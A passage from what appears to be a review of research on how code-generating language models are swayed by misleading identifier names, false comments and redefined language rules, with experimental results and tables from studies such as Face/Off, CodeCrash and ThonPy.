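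The researchers compared the structure of each program before and after renaming to check that only names had changed. Three of the four main tasks used 600 functions with descriptions from CodeSearchNet, a collection of code from GitHub. Models had to judge whether a description matched a function, find the function for a description, or summarize a function in one sentence. The fourth task, completing a half-written function, used HumanEval, a set of problems that Chen and colleagues wrote by hand to test Codex. The larger models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2.

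In the matching task, GPT-4o-mini was right 88.3 percent of the time with the original names, 84.7 percent with similar names, 79.7 percent with neutral names and 67.9 percent with misleading names. Nearly all of the additional errors came from rejecting correct descriptions. The model accepted 76.5 percent of correct descriptions with the original names but only 39.2 percent with misleading names. This does not show that the misleading names led the model to a particular wrong reading, because a model that could not tell what a function did might also reject more descriptions.

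Shen and colleagues therefore changed the task so that the model had to choose between two descriptions, one of the function itself and one of the donor. Random guessing would score 50 percent.

| Model | Original names | Neutral names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8 | 81.4 | 52.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6 | 98.6 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0 | 98.6 | 78.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0 | 99.0 | 76.1 |

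Three of the four models did as well, or nearly as well, with neutral names as with the originals. Neutral names carry almost no information, so these models could evidently choose the right description from the code alone. With misleading names, they picked the donor's description in 21 to 27 percent of cases, even though the code was the same. A loss of information cannot explain this, because the neutral names had already removed that information. GPT-3.5-turbo did somewhat worse with neutral names than with the originals, but the misleading names must also have steered it, since it fell further with them, from 81.4 to 52.4 percent.

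When the names were misleading, the summaries were closer to the description of the function those names came from than to a random description, though they were still closest to the correct one. The function's name seems to matter most. When the researchers replaced a single name in each program, changing the function name lowered the summary scores more than changing a parameter or variable name, even though function names occurred least often.

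### Completing a half-written function

Completion is the Face/Off task closest to everyday use of a code-generating model. The model received the first line of a function and part of its body, but no description of what it should do. The table gives pass@1 in percent:

| Model | Original | Similar | Neutral | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 66.9 | 61.4 | 65.4 | 55.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 62.2 | 52.3 | 58.3 | 40.9 |
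| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 86.2 | 83.1 | 89.4 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.2 | 76.4 | 83.9 | 73.2 |

Every model scored lowest with misleading names, and higher with neutral names than with similar ones. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 scored slightly higher with neutral names than with the original ones. Shen and colleagues suggest that a similar name can bring in its own associations, while a neutral placeholder brings in none, but they did not test this explanation separately.

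One example is a function that computes the mean absolute deviation, the average distance of the numbers in a list from their mean. The prompt already contained the line that computes the mean. GPT-3.5-turbo completed the function correctly with the original names and with neutral ones. When the function was named "even_odd_count" and the mean was stored in "even_count", the model wrote code that counts the even and odd numbers and returns the difference. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4, the correct answer is 1, but the generated code returns 0.

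It is debatable whether this completion is a mistake. A half-written function has no fixed behavior for renaming to preserve, because what it does depends on the missing lines. With no description in the prompt, the name "even_odd_count" is the clearest sign of what the programmer wants, and a human colleague might well conclude that the line computing a mean was the error. The completion fails the tests because they still check for the original function's behavior. The completion scores show that names strongly influence what a model writes, but the choice between two descriptions is better evidence that a model follows names even when the code contradicts them.

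### When the names hardly matter

Shen and colleagues also ran a control with 317 variables whose type (such as whole number, text or list) was clear from how nearby code used them. Three models had to identify the type when the variable had its original name, a neutral name, or a misleading name that usually belongs to a different type. Compared with the original names, the neutral and misleading names changed accuracy by between −3.2 and +2.2 percentage points, and none of these differences was statistically significant. GPT-4o-mini scored slightly higher with the misleading names (84.9 percent) than with the originals (82.6 percent).

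So models do not follow names in every task. But in the control, the answer is nearby in the code, and the researchers changed only one name, leaving the rest of the program's vocabulary in place. Either difference from the main tasks could explain the small effect. Many of the questions were also easy because the types were simple.

The models tested in Face/Off are a limitation. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini were already far behind the best models when the paper appeared, and none of the larger models is from the current generation of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The programs are also short, and real projects have documentation and tests that could correct a false impression.

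### Trying to make models discount names

Shen and colleagues tried warning the model about misleading names in the summarization task. One prompt included examples of renamed code with correct summaries. Another told the model that someone might have altered the names and instructed it to rewrite the code with neutral names before summarizing it. They also combined the two. These prompts improved several of the scores under misleading names, but none closed the gap with the scores under original names, which hardly changed.

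For smaller models, the researchers changed the training data instead. They trained each one to write summaries from code with original names, from code with neutral names, or from an equal mixture. The results for DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B are typical. The scores measure how far the wording overlaps with a human-written description:

| Training data | Original names | Neutral names | Misleading names |
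|---|---|---|---|
| Original names | 22.22 | 13.63 | 12.31 |
| Neutral names | 20.73 | 17.87 | 15.95 |
| Equal mixture | 21.34 | 17.81 | 13.17 |

Training only on neutral names protected the model most against misleading names, but it also made the model use good names less. Training on the mixture kept more of the benefit of good names but protected less against misleading ones. Most names in real code are reasonably accurate, so a developer would need a special reason, such as work on deliberately disguised software, to accept worse results on ordinary code.

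The scoring favors good names to some extent, because human descriptions of functions often use the same words as the identifiers. A model that can copy those words scores higher, whether or not it has followed the code. A task with one exact answer avoids this problem.

### Predicting what a program returns

In output prediction, a model has to work out a program's result for a given input without running the program. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) tested this on two collections of Python code. ClassEval consists of classes, which bundle related functions and data, and LiveCodeBench consists of solutions to programming-contest problems. In their first experiment, removing the names lowered accuracy from 85.7 to 76.1 percent on ClassEval and from 85.4 to 71.2 percent on LiveCodeBench. Since the names do not affect the result, a reader who traced every step correctly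 would have been just as accurate without them.

Le and colleagues then compared four kinds of new names: neutral placeholders, strings of characters that look alike, terms from unrelated fields such as medicine, and misleading names such as "compute_max" for a function that adds. These are the results on LiveCodeBench, in percent:

| Model | Original | Neutral | Look-alike | Unrelated field | Misleading |
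|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.9 | 75.5 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.8 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2 | 65.3 | 56.4 | 63.9 | 75.5 |

Misleading names lowered the four models' scores by 3.2 points on average, neutral names by about 7, and look-alike strings by 14.1, which is quite different from the order in Face/Off. The models were prompted to trace the program step by step, and for tracing, it probably matters more that names are easy to tell apart than that they are accurate. Even when "best" and "score" are both misleading, they are easier to tell apart than two long strings of similar characters. On ClassEval, neutral and misleading names each lowered scores by roughly 4 points, but that test had only 37 programs, so small differences mean little.

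Some of the loss may come from memorization, since models may have seen these public programs and their outputs in training. To test this, Le and colleagues gave the programs new inputs that lead to different outputs, and counted how often a model still gave the old output. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o did so for 13 programs with the original names, 5 with look-alike names and 2 with misleading names. Llama 4 Maverick did so for 9, 5 and 3. DeepSeek V3 never did, and renaming also hurt it the least.

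Le and colleagues conclude that familiar names can prompt models to recall memorized answers, and that scores on public tests therefore overstate how well models reason about code. Their counts fit the first conclusion well, but how much memorization inflates the scores is less clear. Misleading names nearly stopped GPT-4o from giving old outputs, but its accuracy on the original inputs fell by only 0.6 points, so it could apparently compute most of the answers it might otherwise have remembered.

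Names also mattered more when a model had to say what a program was for. GPT-4o recognized one ClassEval program as the game Minesweeper, but after the names were removed, it described updates to a grid line by line. Across ClassEval, its score for summarizing whole classes, as judged by GPT-4o itself, fell from 87.3 to 58.7. Its summaries of the contest solutions barely got worse. Most variables in those programs have names of one or two letters, and a standard algorithm can be recognizable from its structure.

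### Misleading comments and reasoning models

Programs also contain comments, which are notes for human readers that the computer skips. A comment can go out of date when someone changes the code without updating it. In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested how false comments affect output prediction. They used LiveCodeBench and CRUXEval, a collection of short artificial programs whose functions are all called "f".

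Among 17 models that answered directly, false descriptions of the code lowered accuracy by 13.5 points on average, while neutral names lowered it by 4.6. The loss from neutral names was 8.2 points on LiveCodeBench and 2.4 on CRUXEval, a difference Lam and colleagues attribute to LiveCodeBench's meaningful function names.

Telling the models to ignore comments made almost no difference when they had to answer immediately. GPT-4o scored 45.7 percent on LiveCodeBench with false comments and 45.9 percent when also told to ignore them. The instruction helped more when the models reasoned step by step. DeepSeek-V3, reasoning this way with false comments, scored 70.2 percent without the instruction and 82.1 percent with it. Without false comments, it scored 92.1 percent.

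Three reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, did much better. A combination of neutral names, rewritten conditions and useless code lowered their scores by less than 2 points, compared with 14 points for the 17 other models. False descriptions still lowered the reasoning models' scores by about 3 to 12 points. Comments with a plausible but wrong hint about the result caused a much larger drop for o3-mini, which fell from 100 to 71.6 percent on LiveCodeBench at its high reasoning setting. It lost less at its low setting, 19.6 points, so more reasoning did not reduce the loss. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B lost only about 1 point on the same problems, but they used more than twice the computation. In one case, QwQ-32B worked out the right answer, then kept reconsidering it because of the hint, and ended by writing "Hmm" more than 12,000 times.

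Results for later models are mixed. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TREAT*, tested 26 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and report an average decline of 14.1 percent under changes like those in *CodeCrash*. This average includes much weaker models, such as GPT-3.5-turbo and an 8-billion-parameter Llama, so it is a poor guide to the best ones. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) gives separate scores for three newer models on CRUXEval:

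| Model | Original | Renamed variables |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.24 | 98.37 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.20 | 93.88 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.24 | 75.75 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 started from the same score, but renaming barely changed Gemini 3 Pro's score and lowered GPT-5.2's by more than 23 points. The loss of meaningful names probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because the functions in CRUXEval have no informative names, and the weaker models in *CodeCrash* lost only 2.4 points on the same collection. GPT-5.2 also fell to 76.40 percent when the researchers altered the form of the code in other ways, which suggests that it is more generally sensitive to unfamiliar code.

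The effect is smaller in most reasoning models, and in Gemini 3 Pro it nearly vanishes for renamed variables. But a high score on ordinary code does not guarantee that a model will handle renamed code well, and a plausible false comment can mislead even a model that does. These results may not hold for the stronger models that OpenAI and Google have released since.

### Human readers and first impressions

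Programmers rely on names too, and with good reason, since names are usually right and reading them is much faster than tracing every line. Psychologists who study programming use the term "beacons" for familiar features that suggest what a piece of code is for, and they have found that a misleading beacon can give people a false first idea of a program. Shen and colleagues accept this, and say that neither people nor models should ignore names. They think the important question is how a reader's conclusion changes when a useful cue conflicts with other evidence. A programmer who expects "highest_score" to return a maximum should change her mind when she reaches the division on the last line.

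In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026), 50 computer science students predicted the output of short programs. They were right 40.5 percent of the time with the original variable names, 38.7 percent with neutral names and 38.0 percent with misleading ones. These differences are small, but the experiment probably understates how much people rely on names, because the researchers hid the function's real name even in the original version.

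In most conditions, students tended to take less time on correct answers than on wrong ones, presumably because those who understood a program did not need long. When the names were misleading, correct answers took longer than wrong ones. Nguyen and colleagues take this to mean that quick readers trusted the names, while slower readers followed the values through the code and reached the correct answer. However, the students chose their own pace, so the slower ones may have differed in other ways, such as motivation.

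In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) gave the same problems to seven small models. The best, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1, scored 63.8 percent with original names, 64.2 percent with neutral names and 51.8 percent with misleading names. It was more accurate than the students overall, but misleading names reduced its accuracy more than theirs. The most experienced students improved from 40.5 percent with original names to 55.6 percent with misleading ones, and no model showed a comparable improvement. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen treat this as a sign that experts depend less on names, but the percentages correspond to 17 of 42 and 15 of 27 answers, so the rise could easily be chance.

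To correct a false impression given by a name, a reader has to work out where each value comes from and where it goes. Su and McMillan (2025), in *Do Code LLMs Do Static Analysis?*, found that GPT-4o, Google's Gemini and two smaller models were generally poor at producing explicit maps of these flows, although they wrote and summarized code well. This may be one reason models of that period followed misleading names. Later reasoning models predict program outputs well, which suggests that they trace programs much better.

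A model can also explain code correctly but keep a wrong name in it. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on a program that simulates forces between objects, in which he had named the force that pushes objects apart "attraction". The model corrected such false names when the code was readable. He then disguised the program heavily, storing its names in an encoded list, and asked the model to make it readable again. The model decoded the false names and used them in every baseline run. In 15 of 17 runs, it also wrote comments that described the force correctly.

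Instructions to check each name against the mathematics failed in all 12 runs, including those that warned of deliberately false names. When Guzmán Lorenzo asked for a fresh implementation instead, the false names appeared in only one of five runs. The original request was to restore a program, and a careful restorer might keep the existing names, so the model may have interpreted its task reasonably. The study covers only two programs, and its author judged the comments himself, knowing which names were false. But the restored program has a force called "attraction" that pushes objects apart, and the next programmer or model to work on it may assume the name is accurate.

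## Experiments that change the rules of a programming language

Besides renaming parts of a program without changing its behavior, researchers can keep familiar names and symbols and change what they mean. The prompt states a rule that contradicts common usage, such as that the plus sign subtracts, and the model then has to write a program or predict the result of one. The prompt contains everything the model needs for the right answer. If the model understood the rule and still treats plus as addition, its habit has outweighed the rule in the prompt.

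A wrong answer can also have other causes. The model may have misread the rule, or the new rule may make the task harder for people as well as models. Some of the experiments check for these causes.

### Swapping two built-in functions

Python has built-in functions that every program can use, such as `len`, which returns the length of a list, and `print`, which displays a value. A programmer can reassign these names. Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, illustrate their test with this prompt:

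```python
len, print = print, len

def print_len(x):
    "Print the length of x"
```

After the first line, `len` displays a value and `print` returns a length. The correct continuation is therefore `len(print(x))`, not the usual `print(len(x))`. For the list 4, 7, 9, the correct line displays the length, 3. The usual line displays the whole list and then stops with an error, because `len` now returns `None`, which has no length.

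The researchers collected 1,000 functions from 559 Python projects on GitHub. Each function came with a short description and used at least two built-in functions. Above each function, they added a line that swaps two built-ins chosen at random. This made the original body of the function wrong, so they also created a corrected version with the two names swapped.

The researchers calculated the probability each model assigned to each of the two bodies as a continuation of the prompt, and counted an answer as correct if the right body was more probable. They tested OPT from Meta, CodeGen from Salesforce, FLAN-T5 from Google, and GPT-3, InstructGPT and Codex from OpenAI. Every model assigned the wrong body a higher probability every time.

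A model could score zero even if the swap line affected its predictions. For example, it would still have scored zero if the line had raised the probability of the correct body from one in a million to one in five. Many of these models had also been trained only to continue text, and the prompt did not tell them to follow the swap line. Such a line is so unusual in public code that the most likely explanation for it may be a joke or a mistake.

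Chat models were a better test of whether a model can follow the rule when asked. The researchers could not obtain probabilities for these models, so they showed each one both versions and asked it to select the correct one. Two Claude models chose correctly 10 to 18 percent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 did so less than 4 percent of the time. Random choices would have been right half the time, so the models were consistently choosing the version that looked normal. In a few longer conversations, the researchers gave GPT-4 hints, but it still did not produce the correct code.

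### Why larger models did worse

In some model families, the larger models did worse than the smaller ones, a pattern called inverse scaling. Since every model had an accuracy of zero, Miceli-Barone and colleagues compared them by loss, which goes up as the right body's share of the probability goes down. A share of one in ten gives a loss of 2.3, and a share of one in a hundred gives 4.6. The table shows the correlation between model size and loss, where a value near 1 means that loss rose steadily with size:

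| Model family | Correlation |
|---|---|
| OPT | 0.94 |
| GPT-3 | 0.97 |
| InstructGPT | 0.94 |
| CodeGen, several programming languages | 0.46 |
| CodeGen, trained further on Python | 0.10 |
| Codex | −1.00 |
| FLAN-T5 | 0.01 |

Inverse scaling was strong in the OPT and GPT-3 families. The trend was mostly flat for CodeGen, Salesforce's family of programming models. Codex appeared to have the opposite trend, but the researchers had only two sizes of it, so the correlation had to be either 1 or −1. The other families also had few sizes, so all the trends are uncertain.

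The account of priors and fit may explain this. As a made-up example, if a small model's prior favors the usual code by 100 to 1 and the swap line is evidence of 10 to 1 for the unusual code, the usual code still leads by 10 to 1. A larger model has learned more about ordinary Python, so its prior might be 10,000 to 1. Even if it draws five times as much evidence from the swap line, or 50 to 1, the usual code leads by 200 to 1. On this account, the larger model has a higher loss even though it uses the swap line better.

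Memorization may also have contributed, since the functions came from public projects and larger models tend to memorize more.

It is not clear what kind of training produced the trend. The OPT and GPT-3 families, which learned mainly from ordinary text, showed inverse scaling, and the code models did not. This might suggest that training on ordinary text was the cause, but FLAN-T5 also learned mainly from text and showed no clear trend. The CodeGen models with extra Python training did worse than the versions Salesforce built them from, which would be expected if the problem came from Python code.

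### Counting from one

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tried a milder change than swapping built-ins. They told models about a made-up language, ThonPy, which is the same as Python except that it counts list positions from one instead of zero. The models had almost certainly seen this convention before, because the widely used languages MATLAB and R also count from one.

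One of their prompts contains a one-line function that adds up some of the even numbers in a list. Spelled out in more steps, it looks like this:

```python
def add_some_evens(numbers):
    total = 0
    for position in range(1, len(numbers), 2):
        if numbers[position] % 2 == 0:
            total = total + numbers[position]
    return total
```

For the list 4, 5, 6, 7, 2, 122, the function adds the even numbers at positions 1, 3 and 5. In Python, these positions hold 5, 7 and 122, and only 122 is even, so the result is 122. In ThonPy, they hold 4, 6 and 2, which are all even, so the result is 12.

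Wu and colleagues asked models to write programs for the 164 HumanEval problems in both languages. On 53 of the problems, the reference solution fails its tests if positions start at one, so these problems show best whether a model has adapted. The table gives pass@1 on them in percent:

| Model | Python | ThonPy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 68.9 | 25.1 |
| Claude | 47.6 | 15.7 |
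| PaLM-2 | 29.2 | 7.4 |

For the other 111 problems, the reference solution works under either rule. The published scores imply that GPT-4 fell from about 90 to about 81 percent on these problems. A model that ignored the new rule and wrote something like the reference solution would have scored the same under both rules, so some of the failures probably came from faulty attempts to follow the new one.

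Wu and colleagues also had models predict what programs would return. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step, it was right in 73.5 percent of cases for Python and 24.8 percent for ThonPy. To check whether the models understood the rule, the researchers added simple questions, such as which letter is at position 4 of "qrstu" ("u" in Python, "t" in ThonPy). GPT-4 answered 90.9 percent of these correctly for ThonPy, so it mostly understood the rule but often failed to apply it in a longer calculation. GPT-3.5 answered only 25.9 percent correctly, so its low scores may largely reflect a failure to understand the rule.

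Familiarity with the alternative rule also seems to matter. In another of the study's tasks, GPT-4 added two-digit numbers in bases other than 10. Without step-by-step reasoning, it was right 82.3 percent of the time in base 8 and 63.0 percent in base 16, which are both common in computing, but only 23.4 percent in base 9 and 38.4 percent in base 11, which are rarely used. With step-by-step reasoning, adding 16 worked examples to the prompt raised its accuracy in base 9 from 38.6 percent to 88.4 percent.

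A person who has programmed in Python for years would also make mistakes in ThonPy. Wu and colleagues expect that people could adapt given enough time, but did not test this. Models that did better under the usual rules mostly did better under the changed ones too. This suggests that some of the skill carries over, so Wu and colleagues do not conclude that models only recite.

### Operators that exchange meanings

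Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, use a small C-like language that has only whole numbers, conditions and loops. The prompt contains the language's complete rules. In the swapped version, plus exchanges meanings with minus, multiplication with division, "less than" with "greater than", "equal" with "not equal", and "and" with "or".

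This made-up program is short enough to trace by hand:

```c
int a; int b; int ans;
a = 8;
b = 2;
if (a > b) { ans = (a + b); }
else { ans = (a * b); }
```

| Step | Normal rules | Swapped rules |
|---|---|---|
| `a > b` | 8 is greater than 2, so true | 8 is not less than 2, so false |
| Next line to run | `ans = (a + b)` | `ans = (a * b)` |
| Value of `ans` | 8 + 2 = 10 | 8 ÷ 2 = 4 |

A reader who remembers that ">" has changed but forgets that "*" has too gets 16, and one who makes the opposite mistake gets 6. Reading one operator the usual way is enough to make the answer wrong, and the chance of doing so grows with the length of the program.

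A third version of the language avoids the contradiction by replacing the usual symbols with letters from the script of Caucasian Albanian, an extinct language. The rules define what each letter does. A model is unlikely to have strong associations with these letters, so they provide a baseline for the swapped operators, just as neutral names provided one for misleading names in Face/Off.

Thimmaiah and colleagues wrote each set of rules in two notations. Small-step semantics has a separate rule for every small operation, such as looking up one variable or adding two numbers. Each rule in the K framework covers more of the work. The researchers first tested whether the models could read the notations by having them match rules to English descriptions, and most models made almost no mistakes.

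The main task was to predict the final value of every variable. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 162 programs adapted from human-written code, with the rules in K notation:

| Model | Normal rules | Unknown letters | Swapped operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 94 | 97 |
| GPT-5-mini | 99 | 94 | 79 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 82 | 71 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 84 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B Qwen version) | 93 | 72 | 21 |
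| Llama 3.3 70B, step by step | 75 | 56 | 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini, step by step | 78 | 38 | 2 |

Every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse with swapped operators than with unknown letters, and most did much worse, even though the programs with swapped operators looked ordinary. This is good evidence that the operators' usual meanings interfered.

Reasoning step by step did not help the older models with swapped operators. It raised GPT-4o-mini's score under normal rules from 26 to 78 percent, but lowered its score under swapped rules from 6 to 2 percent. The model probably traced the program more carefully but still used the operators' usual meanings. Notation also affected scores. QwQ 32B scored 71 percent when the swapped rules were in K notation, but only 7 percent when the researchers wrote the same rules in small steps.

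Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only 3 points in K notation and 1 point in the other notation. So a language model can set aside what it has learned about "+" and "<", at least in a program of about 20 lines.

### Longer programs and newer models

Gemini 2.5 Pro did not sustain this performance on longer programs. Thimmaiah and colleagues also tested randomly generated programs with a median length of nearly 800 lines. With normal rules, Gemini scored 69 percent in either notation. With swapped operators, it fell to 26 percent in K notation and 39 percent in small steps. GPT-5-mini fell from 51 to 14 percent in K notation and from 55 to 17 percent in small steps. Nobody writes programs like these by hand, but the results show that a model can follow an unusual rule for a while and then lapse.

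In another task, models had to list every rule that applied as a program ran, along with the values at each step. Gemini did this correctly for only 32 percent of the short programs under the normal small-step rules and 35 percent when the operators were swapped. Swapping the operators did not lower the score, so a habit of using their usual meanings does not explain why it was low.

In a follow-up study from the same group, *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) gave models the easier task of predicting whether a program would run successfully or stop with an error and, if it stopped, which rule it had broken. They used the same two kinds of changed rules but tested only openly available models. The 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 99 percent on human-written programs with normal rules in K notation,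 98 percent with new symbols and 77 percent with swapped operators.

On average, though, new symbols lowered the models' scores in this study more than swapped operators did. The median loss on human-written programs was 32 points with new symbols and 19 with swapped operators. This may be because two of the five kinds of error tested involve the words `break` and `continue`, which the new symbols replaced but the swap left alone. The swap mattered most for division by zero. Under swapped rules, `3045 * 0` is a division by zero and stops the program, while `3045 / 0` is a harmless multiplication. Programs with this error made up a sixth of the test, and several of the strongest models lost only a little more than a sixth of their score, so they may have followed the swapped rules almost everywhere else.

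More recent models can do very well with languages that are merely unfamiliar. Researchers test this with esoteric languages, which programmers invent as jokes or puzzles. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) uses five, including Brainfuck and Whitespace. Each has between 340 and 60,000 times fewer public projects than Python. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) tested newer models on 80 problems in each of four esoteric languages. GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting solved 79 or 80 in every language, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved between 64 and 80. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 65 in one language but at most 6 in each of the others.

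These results do not show that the models can overcome a habit, because Brainfuck does not change the meaning of Python's `len`. An agent that uses metaprogramming, writing a program that produces another program, can also do much of the reasoning in a familiar language.

The early failures became much smaller in the later models tested, but did not disappear. In 2023, GPT-4 almost never picked the right version of a function with swapped built-ins. Two years later, Gemini 2.5 Pro traced short programs almost perfectly in a language with twelve swapped operators. None of these studies includes the models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released in the fall of 2026. Those models would probably do better, especially on long programs, but the published results do not show by how much.

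### Recalled and derived algorithms

When a model writes a well-known algorithm, it may have worked out the steps from the problem or recalled a program from its training. *Are you Synthesizing or Recalling?* (Maveli, Vergari and Cohen, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of recall. A model can repeat a stored text nearly word for word, or it can recall how an algorithm works and write new code for it.

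Across 15 mostly small models tested on 77 famous algorithms, such as Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network, the average pass rate was 41.2 percent. The best model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, passed 88.0 percent of the tests. Pass rates also depended on details that do not change the algorithm. For the same model and algorithm, they fell by more than 10 percentage points when the prompt supplied the network as a table of all possible connections instead of a list of the existing ones.

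This pattern is consistent with models remembering algorithms in particular forms. But working with a table can also require different code, and a model that derived the algorithm from scratch might make mistakes there too. Maveli and colleagues acknowledge that a program's output cannot show how the model arrived at the program. They say a good test would need cases where a remembered program and a derived one behave differently.

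In ThonPy, 53 problems help distinguish recall from reasoning because a remembered Python solution fails them, while a solution worked out from ThonPy's changed rules passes. Passing does not prove that the model derived everything, because it could remember the Python version and adjust the positions. Experienced programmers often work this way, and it makes no difference to the user as long as the adjustment is right.

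### Where the habits come from

These experiments show that something a model learned in training can outweigh a plain statement in the prompt. They provide much less evidence about whether the model learned it from natural-language text.

A model that wrongly counted from zero in ThonPy had probably learned to do so from code, or from tutorials and discussions about code. It almost certainly did not learn this from everyday prose, where the item at the start of a list is called the first item, as in ThonPy. The usual meanings of `print` and `len` also come from Python usage, although the English word "print" fits the function's usual meaning too. Schoolbooks, news articles and programs all use the plus sign in the same way, so no experiment with swapped operators can show which of them a model learned it from.

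A cleaner test would redefine an ordinary word that has no fixed meaning in code. For example, a researcher could tell the model that a company counts a customer as "new" for three years, then check whether the program uses three years or a shorter period. The researcher could then repeat the test with "type B" in place of "new". If the model made more mistakes with "new", the word's everyday meaning would be the likely cause.

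### Similar rules in ordinary work

Few programmers swap `len` and `print` on purpose, but Miceli-Barone and colleagues note that some popular libraries redefine built-in names. A single line that imports everything from a data library can replace Python's own `sum` or `max` with a different function of the same name, and later code may then behave unexpectedly.

Operators also have more than one meaning in everyday code. Thimmaiah and colleagues point out that many languages let programmers define what "+" does for a new kind of data. In Python, adding the lists `[1, 2]` and `[3, 4]` gives `[1, 2, 3, 4]`, but adding the same numbers as arrays from NumPy, a numerical library, gives `[4, 6]`. Both uses appear often in models' training data, so they should cause far less trouble than a rule that exists only in one prompt.

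The rules of a language or library sometimes change between versions. In Python 2, `7 / 2` gives 3, but in Python 3 it gives 3.5. Code for both versions is still on the web, and a model that has learned from old code may write an expression that runs in Python 3 but gives a different result. The Copilot user who kept getting code for outdated versions of a library had a similar problem. Stating the version in the prompt indicates which rule applies, but the experiments suggest that a model may not always follow it, particularly in a long program.

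House conventions and private definitions are probably the most common case. A company may store prices in cents, or have a column called "active" in which 0 means yes. Its weekend may be Friday and Saturday, as in several countries in the Middle East. Python numbers the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, so programmers often test for a weekend with this line:

```python
is_weekend = date.weekday() >= 5
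```

For this company, the line wrongly treats Friday as a working day and Sunday as part of the weekend. The correct test is whether the number is 4 or 5.

Such a request is easier than the experiments in some respects, because it changes one rule instead of the meanings of twelve operators, and the model has probably seen the alternative before. GPT-4 did better at arithmetic in familiar number systems and when it was given worked examples. A programmer can also give the model a few dates with the right answers.

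But the mistake is harder to notice. A program that confuses `len` and `print` often stops with an error, and an agent that runs its own code can see the message and try again. The weekend program runs without an error. If the company uses it to calculate overtime, employees who work on Fridays get too little pay, and those who work on Sundays get too much.

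## Comparisons of models trained on different mixes of text and code

The experiments with renamed functions and swapped operators used models that had already been trained. They showed that a model uses facts and habits when it responds to a request, but not where it learned them. To find that out, researchers have to vary the training data. Several teams have done so, but most wanted to build better models rather than trace mistakes, so their results only partly answer the question.

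### Prose in code and code in prose

Training a model only on code may not keep out world knowledge, because the English in code files can carry facts too. A comment such as "the fiscal year starts in April" can teach a model something about business. Collections of text also contain code, because people post it in tutorials and forums. Before they built Codex, Chen and colleagues noticed that GPT-3 could write simple programs, although OpenAI had not trained it specifically to do so.

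Text collections can contain a lot of code-related material. In *To Code, or Not to Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) needed text without code to study training mixes. They took SlimPajama, a public collection for training language models, and removed everything from GitHub and from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites with many programming questions. This cut the collection by about a fifth, from 627 billion tokens to 503 billion.

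Some developers mix text and code on purpose. The source code category in the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) includes program files, web pages that contain code, summaries of programs, descriptions of tasks, and commit messages, in which programmers explain their changes.

Existing models also differ in too many ways for a simple comparison. Text-based and code-based families behaved differently when researchers swapped `len` and `print`, but they came from different developers, who had used different training methods. A useful study changes only the mix of text and code.

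### Starting from a text model

Researchers can test the value of prose by training two copies of a network on code, one of which has already been trained on general text. When Chen and colleagues did this for Codex, the earlier training on text sped up training on code but did not improve the final model, so the copy without it had evidently learned enough English from the Python files to read the test problems.

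However, those problems require little knowledge of the world. They involve operations on numbers, lists and strings, so a model could do well without knowing what a hematocrit is or which countries belong to the European Union. The Codex comparison therefore cannot show whether training on general text helps or misleads a model when a request depends on such knowledge.

Training on text alone was not enough either, since GPT-3 solved none of the problems. GPT-J, a smaller model trained mostly on text but with 8 percent code from GitHub, solved 11 to 12 percent of them.

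Rozière, Gehring and colleagues (2023), in *Code Llama*, made a similar comparison at Meta and found a more lasting benefit. They took the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a general model trained on 2 trillion tokens, and trained it on another 500 billion, mostly code. They also trained an identical network from scratch on the same kind of data. The model that started from Llama 2 needed only about half of this additional training to reach the loss that the other network had at the end, and the gap between them was still growing.

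Prose may not explain all of the advantage of starting from Llama 2. Llama 2 had already seen 80 billion tokens of code, and its total training was five times as long as that of the network that started from scratch. The additional data was also 7 percent ordinary prose and 8 percent writing about code, such as questions and answers. A model that had read a lot of English would predict those parts better, which lowers its loss even if its programs are no better. However, in preliminary experiments by Rozière and colleagues, adding prose to the training data seemed to improve results on MBPP, whose exercises are described in English.

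### The best mix for writing programs

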